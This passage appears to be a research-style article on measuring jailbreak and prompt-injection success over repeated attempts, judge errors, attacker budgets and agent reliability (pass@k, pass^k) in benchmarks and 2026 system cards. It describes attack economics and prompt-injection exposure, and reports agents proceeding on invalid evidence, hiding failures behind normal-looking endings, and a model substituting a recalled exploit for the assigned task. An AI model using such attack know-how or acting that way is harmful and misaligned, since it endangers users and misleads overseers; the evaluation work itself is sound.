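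Extra attempts may also explain much of the apparent success of elaborate attacks. In a study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods succeeded on 88% of 160 requests to another Llama 2 model, with about 50 attempts per request. Most of the other methods scored below 60%. Sending each request once, without a jailbreak, succeeded on 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, at least one attempt succeeded on 83% of them. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap between repeated plain requests and the best jailbreak is hard to interpret. Even so, an attacker with no special skill might do nearly as well as an expert by asking repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new method with several attempts should first show that it beats repeating the plain request.

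The 83% probably overstates the danger, because many of the requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model answered it.

Changing the number of attempts allowed can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on the Vicuna model. The first method succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, and the second succeeded on 32% with one response per request. When both had at most five responses per request, the first method's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. This change also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

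Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a similar reversal without changing either method. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate by 15 attempts. To predict results for larger budgets, they estimate how many requests have a success rate near zero. Their formula relates the share of goals that an attacker has not reached after N attempts to the share after a smaller number, n:

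1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^b

The exponent b plays the same role as in the power law for pass@k. If 40% of goals remain unachieved after 100 attempts and b is 0.3, about 20% will remain after 1,000. With 100 attempts per request, the researchers predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method. The formula assumes that the attack stays the same, so it can't predict the success of someone who learns from failures.

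Some attackers get only one chance at the real target, so they need an attack that works every time. To identify such attacks, *The Great Pretender* (2026) also scores each attack by the share of requests on which all k attempts succeed, which is the attacker's pass^k.

### The same requests under stricter judges

In an experiment published in October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much judging errors can accumulate over repeated attempts. They sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 100 times each, at a common default temperature and without a jailbreak. They then used three automated judges and one author's informal reading to count the requests that got at least one successful response.

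| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Search for common refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with detailed criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by one author | about 42% |

The first judge counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. Some of these responses were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request. The language model counted a response as a success only if it answered the request specifically and convincingly.

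The stricter judge may also be wrong. The researchers had not measured its accuracy for this task, they ran the experiment only once, and the informal reading was subjective. But when they sent each request a single time, all three automated judges found no successes, so even the lowest figure in the table suggests that many harmful responses appear only after repeated requests.

A low success rate per attempt could explain this pattern. Suppose the model complies 2% of the time with half of the requests and never with the rest. A test with one attempt per request would produce no successes 60% of the time, but with 100 attempts per request, 43% of the requests would succeed at least once.

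The choice of judge also affects comparisons between attacks. In the same paper's main experiment, which tested eight types of attack on three models, one type ranked first under the phrase search, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under the stricter judge, with 2.7%.

The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case where an attack succeeded less often against Claude Haiku than against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge (24% versus 40%), but more often when ChatGPT was the judge (64% versus 36%). They therefore advise evaluators to measure a judge's errors separately for each model and attack, because a judge with the same overall accuracy on two models can still make one look safer. In their example, a judge is 80% accurate on two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, but its labels give rates of 46% for one and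 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

### What limits an attacker's attempts

An attacker can make many attempts only if they can afford them and avoid being stopped. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak for four leading models, defined as one that worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers, who work with the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that experts had helped to choose.

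| Model | Reusable jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Reusable jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise can replace many attempts. At these rates, an attacker choosing at random would need about 16 combinations on average to find a reusable jailbreak for Grok 4.5, while an attacker with expert guidance would need one or two. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit for someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools. The test excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so it doesn't show how much an adaptive attacker would have to spend.

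Reusable jailbreaks also let attackers make far fewer attempts per harmful request than ASR@k, with its k attempts per goal, might suggest. An attacker who has found one can use it for many goals, most of which will need only one further attempt.

With a limited budget, an attacker also has to choose between repeating one attack and trying others. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran 384 attacks 50 times each against a system based on GPT-4o. Many almost never worked, while others succeeded much more often. Finding one of the better attacks may therefore be more useful than repeating a poor one, and the average success rate doesn't show how many good attacks there are.

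Attackers can also use what others have learned. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a public competition in which over 60,000 of 1.8 million attempts (about 3%) succeeded. The organisers used the competition data to build a set of test attacks, which had a success rate of nearly 100% across all the agents they tested. Someone who starts with a collection like this needs far fewer attempts than the original participants.

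A later competition attracted more than 400 people, who made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model. This is weak evidence about any particular model, because each faced about 19,000 attempts on average. Even if only one attempt in 5,000 worked, 19,000 independent attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The number of successes is more informative, and it differed sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on the less resistant ones, but not the reverse.

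Detection can stop an attacker before they run out of money. If an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. A provider that closes each account after ten failures would force the attacker to open seven accounts, which may be harder than paying for the attempts. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that someone refused by one model will probably try others until they give up, attract the attention of security staff or find a model with weaker safeguards. Account bans therefore limit attempts on one service but not an attacker's total attempts, and they have no effect on someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

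Real attackers may also learn less from each failure than attackers in an experiment, so experiments that give attackers detailed information may overestimate how quickly real ones improve. Chen, Zhang and colleagues revised each attack using a record of the agent's actions, and reset the test environment before every attempt. Someone who plants text on a public website may never find out why the attack failed. In one of the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, which used a weaker attacker, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario when its reasoning was hidden, but in only 92% of scenarios when the attacker could read it.

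In other cases, attackers get many attempts without doing anything more. Each time an agent visits a page with planted text, the attacker gets another chance, possibly against a different user. If the text works 0.5% of the time and agents visit the page 1,000 times, the attacker can expect about five successes.

Safety assessors can include these limits in a forecast of misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models how a user's chance of success grows with continued effort, and simulates what would happen if someone published a jailbreak. The simulation assumes that publication would not change how often people try, so the forecast would be too low if an easy jailbreak encouraged more attempts.

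## Experiments that repeat the same agent task

Researchers who test agents for unattended work, such as issuing refunds, repeat each task and count how often every attempt succeeds. When they also report pass@k for the same attempts, readers can tell whether a failing agent can't do a task or does it only some of the time.

### The first pass^k results

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 because pass@k was less suited to customer service than to programming, where tests can be used to identify a good attempt. Their benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, the agent reads a policy document, talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. It passes if the final database matches the only correct outcome and its messages contain the information the customer needed.

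GPT-4o, the best model in the comparison, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks but had a pass^8 of just under 25%. If every retail task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

Success did not always mean that the agent had followed the rules. Without the policy document, GPT-4o's single-attempt score fell from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks but only from 61% to 57% on the retail tasks, where most successes apparently came from common sense.

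GPT-4o is now old, but later tests have adopted pass^k, sometimes under the wrong name. Khanal and colleagues quote GPT-4o's 25% as pass@8, which is impossible because 25% is below its pass@1, and pass@8 can never be lower than that.

### Two models with almost the same average

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Their test, Thinkingbox-Bench, covers online retail, hotel booking, car insurance, a digital bank's internal IT desk, and IT and personnel support at a consulting firm. The companies and records are fictional, but the tasks follow patterns in confidential business cases.

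A language model plays the user and reveals some facts only when the agent asks for them. Software resets the database before each attempt and compares it with the required result afterwards. An attempt fails if a change is missing, a value is wrong or there is an extra change. The table lists the six models with the highest pass@1.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Reported pass^20 | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never passed |
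|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 102 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20. Kimi K3 is one point behind it on pass@1, within the margin of error, and has the highest pass@20 of the 18 models. But Kimi K3's pass^20 is less than half of Astra's.

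Most of the reported pass^20 figures are too high. Li and colleagues say that they raised each task's observed success rate to the power 20, so a task that the model passed in 19 of 20 attempts scores 36%. They preferred this method because the unbiased formula gives zero to every task with fewer than 20 successes, which barely separates the weaker models. With 20 attempts per task, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the model passed every time, which is 45.6% for Astra and 13.4% for Kimi K3. For Claude Opus 5, the unbiased estimate equals the reported figure, which suggests that they calculated that model's figure differently. Opus 5 and Astra still rank first and second by the unbiased estimate.

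According to the same table, Astra succeeded on about 5,910 of its 10,140 attempts, and 4,620 of those successes came from the 231 tasks it passed every time. Kimi K3 had about 5,820 successes, but only 1,360 came from tasks it passed every time.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks always passed | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks sometimes passed | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never passed | 147 | 31 |
| Share of all successes that came from tasks always passed | 78% | 23% |
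| Success rate on tasks sometimes passed | 50% | 55% |

Astra and Kimi K3 each succeeded about half the time on the tasks they passed sometimes but not always, but Kimi K3 had more than three times as many of these tasks. Astra resembles the all-or-nothing system described earlier, while Kimi K3 is closer to the coin-flip system.

Whether Kimi K3 or Astra is the better choice depends on the user. With a reliable checker and 20 attempts, Kimi K3 would solve 94% of these tasks and Astra 71%. A company whose staff keep sending the same few dozen requests could find out which of them Astra always handles and give it only those. For someone with a single new request, the two models are about equally good. Both fail about 42% of the time, which is far too often for either to work unattended across all 507 tasks.

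### Failures that look like successes

A user can benefit from Kimi K3's high pass@20 only if something detects the failed attempts. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failures by 12 models to see whether simple signs would reveal them. In 81% of the failures, the agent ended the conversation normally after using a tool that changes records. In 67%, its last tool call also returned no error. Someone who read only the agent's messages and looked for error reports would therefore miss most failures.

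In 43% of these failures, the final database also contained an unintended extra change that another attempt would not undo.

Some features of the test make the agents look less reliable than they are. Li and colleagues count faults in the surrounding software as failed attempts. The simulated user can also cause failures by inventing facts. Two AI judges flagged 6% of the simulated user's messages in a sample of conversations, but human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked.

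Other features make the agents look better. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the judge ignores what the agent tells the user, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly still passes. The simulated user always cooperates and never changes its mind.

### When a low pass^k mostly means inability

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores in *APEX-Accounting*. They ran nine models eight times on each of 160 accounting tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions for ten fictional companies. An attempt succeeded only if it met every criterion experts had written for the task. The highest pass@8 was 21.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1, and the highest pass^8 was 2.6%, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

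These pass^8 scores mostly reflect inability rather than inconsistency. Even the model with the highest pass@8 never produced a fully correct answer on 78.5% of the tasks, and greater consistency alone would not help with those. Of the 360 Thinkingbox tasks that Astra solved at least once, it passed 231 on every attempt, so its pass^20 was low mainly because it never solved the other 147 tasks. If an evaluator publishes only pass^k, readers can't tell inability from inconsistency.

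Errors by the judge make the accounting scores harder to interpret. Benchek and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with the majority of three experts on 97% of individual criteria. It wrongly failed 2.6% of the criteria that answers had met. If its mistakes were independent, a flawless answer to a task with ten criteria, the median in this test, would pass 77% of the time, and a flawless agent would have a pass^8 of 13%.

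The judge also wrongly passed 3.2% of the criteria that answers had missed. An agent that always missed exactly one of ten criteria would have about a 19% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. Judging errors could therefore have raised pass@8 and lowered pass^8, so the judge may account for some of the gap between them.

### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied why agents give inconsistent results. They used OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a desktop computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. An agent based on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%.

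One possible cause was the random choice of tokens. The researchers removed this randomness, including any caused by server load, from three smaller models. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three still had a pass^3 well below their pass@1, so removing the randomness did not make them fully reliable.

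Vague instructions mattered more. The researchers rewrote each task to state what the judge would look for, without explaining how to do the task. In separate experiments, they let agents retry a failed task up to five times. Some agents learned only that they had failed, while others also heard from a simulated user what was wrong. The table gives pass^3 in each case.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
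|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 and Claude about as much as retries without an explanation did. Some of the original failures therefore happened because the agent interpreted a vague request differently from the judge. Real requests are often vague too, so an agent that asks what the user wants may be more reliable than one that guesses.

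As with the coding tool described earlier, retries hidden inside a product count as one attempt for the user, so a reliable checker can raise the user's pass^k. In this experiment, however, the retries depended on the correct outcome, which was available from the test. A company would need a reliable source of that information to get the same gain.

The agents also varied in how they planned the work. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave GPT-5 a plan based on its earlier successes and failures, and then refined the plan once, its pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. With the same treatment, Claude's fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.2%. A company that wants to reuse successful plans should therefore test whether they help its own agent.

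### Longer tasks and linked failures

An agent that is reliable on short tasks may not be reliable on long ones. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three runs per task. Average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take at least two hours. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on the shortest tasks (94.9%) but fourth highest on the longest (66.7%).

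Length alone doesn't explain the decline. Average success was slightly higher on the longest tasks than on those that take 30 minutes to two hours. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished work, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while scores on document tasks hardly changed (0.74 to 0.71). Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls from an agent.

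Khanal and colleagues also compared their results with what they would expect if the steps of a task failed independently of each other. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four short ones, independent failures would give a success rate of 33% on long tasks, but Qwen3 30B succeeded on only 22%. The researchers conclude that one mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

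That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison. If a task requires every step to succeed, linked mistakes make a flawless run more likely, just as linked attempts raise pass^k. Linked mistakes could still lower the success rate by stopping an agent from recovering, but the long tasks may instead have contained harder steps. The comparison also covers only steps within one attempt, so it can't show whether separate attempts at the same task are independent.

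The computer-use experiments come closer to testing that. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared three runs in the same environment with one run in that environment and two in versions with only cosmetic changes. The changes lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7% and its pass@1 from 70.2% to 67.5%. GPT-5's drop was smaller and not statistically significant, and Kimi K2.5's results hardly changed.

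Claude's result could mean that attempts in an identical environment tend to succeed or fail together, but it doesn't prove this, because a general drop in its success rate in the altered environments would lower pass^3 by about as much. The result still gives companies a reason to vary the environment during testing, because pass^k measured under identical conditions may overstate reliability in a workplace where the software changes.

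### Agents that should stop

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop or change course when their own results show that they should, whereas most agent tests define success as completing the task. Its 97 tasks follow a method that factories use to improve quality. For example, before analysing a manufacturing process, the agent has to check that the measuring instrument is precise enough. If it isn't, any conclusions drawn from its measurements are invalid.

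The researchers created pairs of tasks in which the agent faces the same decision with different data. In one version a check succeeds and the agent should continue, and in the other it fails and the agent should stop or take another route. Averaged over 13 models, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when they should continue and 19% when they should not. Agents correctly reported the result of the check in 272 of the cases where they should not have continued, but acted correctly in only 71 of those 272.

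The 19% comes from a strict rule that counts any forbidden calculation as a mistake, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts who read a sample of reports judged that agents acted on invalid evidence in an estimated 47% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course. The agents were therefore less dangerous than the strict score suggests, but still unreliable.

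Across the 13 models, average pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and average pass^3 from 10% to 29%. The models were weakest on the 18 tasks that required a change of route, where 11 of them had a pass^3 of zero. Continuing was correct at 248 of the 300 decisions in the test, so an agent that almost never stopped could still get most decisions right. To find out whether an agent will stop when it should, an evaluator needs to separately score the decisions where stopping is correct.

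Instructions that make an agent better at recognizing when not to continue can make it worse at ordinary work. When Peng and colleagues told agents that a justified stop would count as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on decisions where it should not continue, but fell from 82% to 67% on decisions where it should. Twelve of the 13 models remained below 50% on the first kind of decision. A company that changes an agent's instructions to make it more cautious should therefore retest both kinds.

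### What pass^k leaves out

Pass^k measures how often an agent succeeds under a test's conditions. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the university's research on agent reliability, lists several things that pass^k can leave out.

Princeton reports that most agents cope well with technical faults, but some are much more sensitive than others to harmless changes in the wording of instructions. Thinkingbox-Bench varies the user's later messages but always begins with the same request, so an agent could pass a task 20 times out of 20 and still fail when a customer phrases the opening request differently. Evaluators can test for this by wording each request several ways and requiring success on all of them.

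Pass^k also treats all failures alike, so an operator needs to know their average cost too. According to Princeton, recent models break rules less often, but the most common violations are still wrong charges and refunds, which can be expensive.

The third omission is whether the agent can predict its own failures. Princeton distinguishes *calibration*, how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, from *discrimination*, whether the agent is more confident on tasks it will solve than on tasks it won't. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person decide which tasks to take over. Princeton finds that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has improved on some tests and worsened on others.

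The Thinkingbox results show how valuable discrimination could be. If Astra could recognise the 147 tasks it never passed and hand them to staff, its success rate would rise from 58% on all tasks to 82% on the rest. If it also handed over the 129 tasks it sometimes passed, it would keep only the 231 it had passed on every attempt. Recognising only the tasks it never passes would help Kimi K3 much less, raising its success rate from 57% to 61%.

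### How far pass^k supports unattended use

A low pass^k is a good reason not to let an agent handle a frequent request unsupervised, provided that the judge is accurate and every failure matters. If failures do little harm and staff can correct them later, the expected loss is a better guide.

A high pass^k supports unattended use only for the kinds of request in the test, and only if the operator can recognise them when they arrive. Astra consistently passed 231 tasks, which could justify letting it handle those requests unattended, but not an inbox that also contains the other 276. For a varied workload, the chance that the next request succeeds is pass@1, which was at most 67% for each of the 18 models.

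Astra probably fails occasionally on some of the 231 tasks it passed in all 20 attempts. If its success rate on a task is 95%, it still has a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row. Choosing tasks for their perfect results therefore makes the agent look more reliable than it is, and a company should rerun the chosen tasks before relying on the agent to do them. Showing that failures are rare takes many more attempts, because 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

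An operator can also add safeguards so that less depends on the score. For example, a refund agent could have a $50 limit, a program that checks each refund against the order record, and a rule that sends unusual requests to staff. That agent can be safe to leave running with a lower pass^k than one with unrestricted access to customers' accounts. The operator should then measure pass^k for the agent and its safeguards together, and count a request that the agent rightly hands to staff as a success.

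## How published assessments of frontier models count attempts

AI developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, use most of the scores discussed so far. Both companies often measure attacks and dangerous abilities by whether at least one of several attempts succeeds. They also publish averages per attempt, which do not always suit the claims they are used to support.

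### Attacks on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts about high-risk biology and 91.5% of those about cyberattacks, compared with 5.8% and 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told AI models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, so these gaps are weak evidence of how Astra and Sol differ in ordinary use.

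OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that hold a conversation and change their approach after each answer. For this it used the *worst-case defender success rate*, which counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks. This is pass^k for refusing, with k = n, so subtracting it from 100% gives the attacker's ASR@n. OpenAI plots the rate against n, so readers can look up the rate for the number of attacks they are worried about. The metric suits this test because a safeguard against severe misuse has to hold every time.

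A model that refused everything would also get a perfect score. OpenAI warns that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well as harmful ones. A worst-case refusal rate therefore needs to be reported with a measure of unnecessary refusals.

OpenAI's internal test for prompt injection reports an average over queries. The share of queries on which the model resisted planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If agents read a page with planted text 1,000 times, the attacker could expect about 38 successes before Astra and two with it. The average suits this kind of attack because the harm adds up over many users, but it doesn't show how likely an attacker is to succeed by trying repeatedly to reach one goal.

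OpenAI reports an outside test in which Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, tried 1,810 attacks from its public contests on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over the attackers' goals, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 8.5%, a persistent attacker would reach about one goal in 12, a risk of hijacking that a reader who saw only the internal test's 99.79% could miss. At that test's failure rate of 0.21%, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time, so repetition explains only part of the difference, and Gray Swan's attacks were probably stronger as well.

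### Counting attempts in tests of ability

OpenAI describes the results of its capability tests as a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs or further training might reveal more ability. Pass@k suits measuring what a model can do, and two of the cyber tests use it or a similar measure.

ExploitBench measures how far an agent gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into an *exploit*, a working attack. It divides progress into 16 stages. OpenAI made five attempts per flaw and counted every stage that any attempt reached. A flaw earned full credit if any attempt ran the attacker's own code. Pooling stages is slightly more generous than scoring the best single attempt, because different attempts can contribute different stages.

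Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that knowledge of old flaws inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. On flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, it ran its own code in only 31.5% of cases. More attempts would not have corrected the inflated score, because the model could use the same knowledge each time.

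In SRE-Bench, agents must work out what 262 compiled programs do without seeing their source code. OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4. At pass@4, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. OpenAI also reports the total amount of text each model generated across all four attempts. Astra generated about a quarter as much as its predecessor.

Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, scored one set of results in two ways. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed nine of the ten long, multi-stage attacks in a test called CyScenarioBench at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed six of the ten, with an average of 27%. Astra completed more of the attacks and was also more consistent on those it could complete. If the average weights all ten attacks equally, Astra succeeded on about 66% of attempts at the nine it completed,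 compared with about 45% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its six.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, write working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. Pass@k suits this definition because it is about what a model can do. The range of targets matters too, since a hundred attempts at one browser would not show that a model can break into many systems.

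In the expert-led part of the assessment, Astra wrote a working browser exploit in 29 hours, then took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Up to 64 copies of Astra worked in parallel. An evaluator could call this one attempt, but it may contain hundreds of failed ideas. For agents that can test their own work and start again, a limit on time or generated text describes the budget better than the number of runs. On ExploitGym, which also tests turning flaws into attacks, OpenAI plots success against the amount of text generated, and Anthropic reports results for two-hour and six-hour limits.

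For the smaller GPT-6 models, OpenAI reports pass@1 on three of the four biology tests that bear on whether a model could help a novice. Pass@1 suits this threat because novices often can't tell which of several answers is right. The fourth test has 60 four-option multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI scores the most common of 32 answers to each (cons@32). The 80% threshold also comes from a majority vote, taken among human experts. GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2%. Pass@32 would have been useless here because random guessing would score 99.99%.

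On the same test, the treatment of refusals mattered more than the number of attempts. Astra scored 63.3%, below the threshold, when refusals counted as wrong, and 90.0%, above it, when OpenAI counted them as right, which it usually does as a precaution.

### Similar averages, different exposure

For each prompt-injection test of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the share of all attempts that succeeded and ASR@k, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table shows results for models with extended reasoning switched on and extra safeguards switched off.

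| Test | Model | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Operating a computer | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Web browsing | Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) |
| Web browsing | Sonnet 5 | 10 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 (7%) |
| Web browsing | Mythos 5 | 10 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 (55%) |

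The first two rows have almost identical averages and the same attack budget, but an attacker could hijack Opus 5 in a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the computer scenarios. The coding test had about 45 successful attacks spread over 13 scenarios, while the computer test had about 15, all in one scenario. A developer could study and fix that one scenario, but the coding weaknesses call for a more general defence.

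The browsing results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 show the opposite pattern. Attacks succeeded four times as often on Opus 5 as on Sonnet 5, but in only two more scenarios. Opus 5 was easier to hijack repeatedly in the scenarios where it was vulnerable. The higher success rate helps an attacker who has one attempt, but hardly helps one who has ten.

Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the number of coding scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to four. With its strongest protections, no attack succeeded in any browsing scenario. But that test allowed only ten attempts per scenario, so it is weaker evidence about an attacker who can make 200.

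Anthropic calls its assumptions deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely get so many attempts or the chance to practise on the exact scenarios tested. In the coding test, however, Gray Swan's automated attacker had trained on those scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5. An attacker that learned from Opus 5's own responses might do better.

In another test, Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests, such as requests to write malware, ten times each on Opus 5. It published only the average refusal rate, which was 89%. The roughly 67 attempts that the model did not refuse could all have come from seven requests, or they could have included at least one for every request. A user willing to ask ten times might therefore have succeeded with anywhere from 11% to 100% of the requests. Anthropic had the data to give the exact figure, which would have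 been a better measure of persistent misuse than the average.

### Why rates from different cards don't compare

Both companies used attacks from Gray Swan's contests and reported how often the attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, so their figures look comparable.

| Success within 15 attempts | Anthropic's card (1,130 attacks) | OpenAI's card (1,810 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not reported |
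| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the two columns differ by seven points. Anthropic used attacks from the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI added some from April. The safeguards may have differed too. Anthropic tested its own models without extra protections and its rivals' models through their public services, which may include such protections. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

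The rates of 2.0% and 8.5% therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as hard to hijack as Astra. It is slightly better to compare each model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested on both sets of attacks. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on one set, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's on the other. This hints that Opus 5 is more robust, but only if the added attacks change every model's rate by the same proportion, which nobody has shown.

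Even a comparison of models within one system card can be unfair. Anthropic notes that the attacks came from a contest in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was a target, so they had already been selected partly for their success against that model.

Progress over time is also hard to judge when the test changes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for that model on an earlier Gray Swan test of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Opus 5's rate is much lower, at 2.0% within 15 attempts, but some of the difference may come from the new attacks and scenarios. Anthropic's comparison on a single set is better evidence, with the rate within 15 attempts falling from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

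Opus 5's figures no longer represent Anthropic's best, because the company has since released stronger models. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls that model its most robust to date on the Gray Swan benchmark. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Ability tests have the same problem. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench pools five attempts, while Opus 5's best score of 70% pools three attempts chosen at random from five. In those Opus 5 runs, software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. On CyScenarioBench, Opus 5 averaged 33.7%, but Anthropic used nine of the attacks and Irregular used ten. The sizes of the gaps suggest that Astra is the stronger hacker, but neither pair of scores measures how much stronger.

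### What a few successes can support

Anthropic also tested whether its models could exploit flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser. It sorted known crashes into 50 groups and made five attempts starting from each, 250 in all. Opus 5 produced 131 full exploits. The total gives pass@1 exactly but leaves pass@5 and pass^5 uncertain, because the successes could be concentrated in some groups or spread across all of them.

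| Model | Full exploits in 250 attempts | pass@1 | Possible pass@5 | Possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 22 | 8.8% | 10–44% | 0–8% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% | 54–100% | 0–52% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% | 90–100% | 42–88% |

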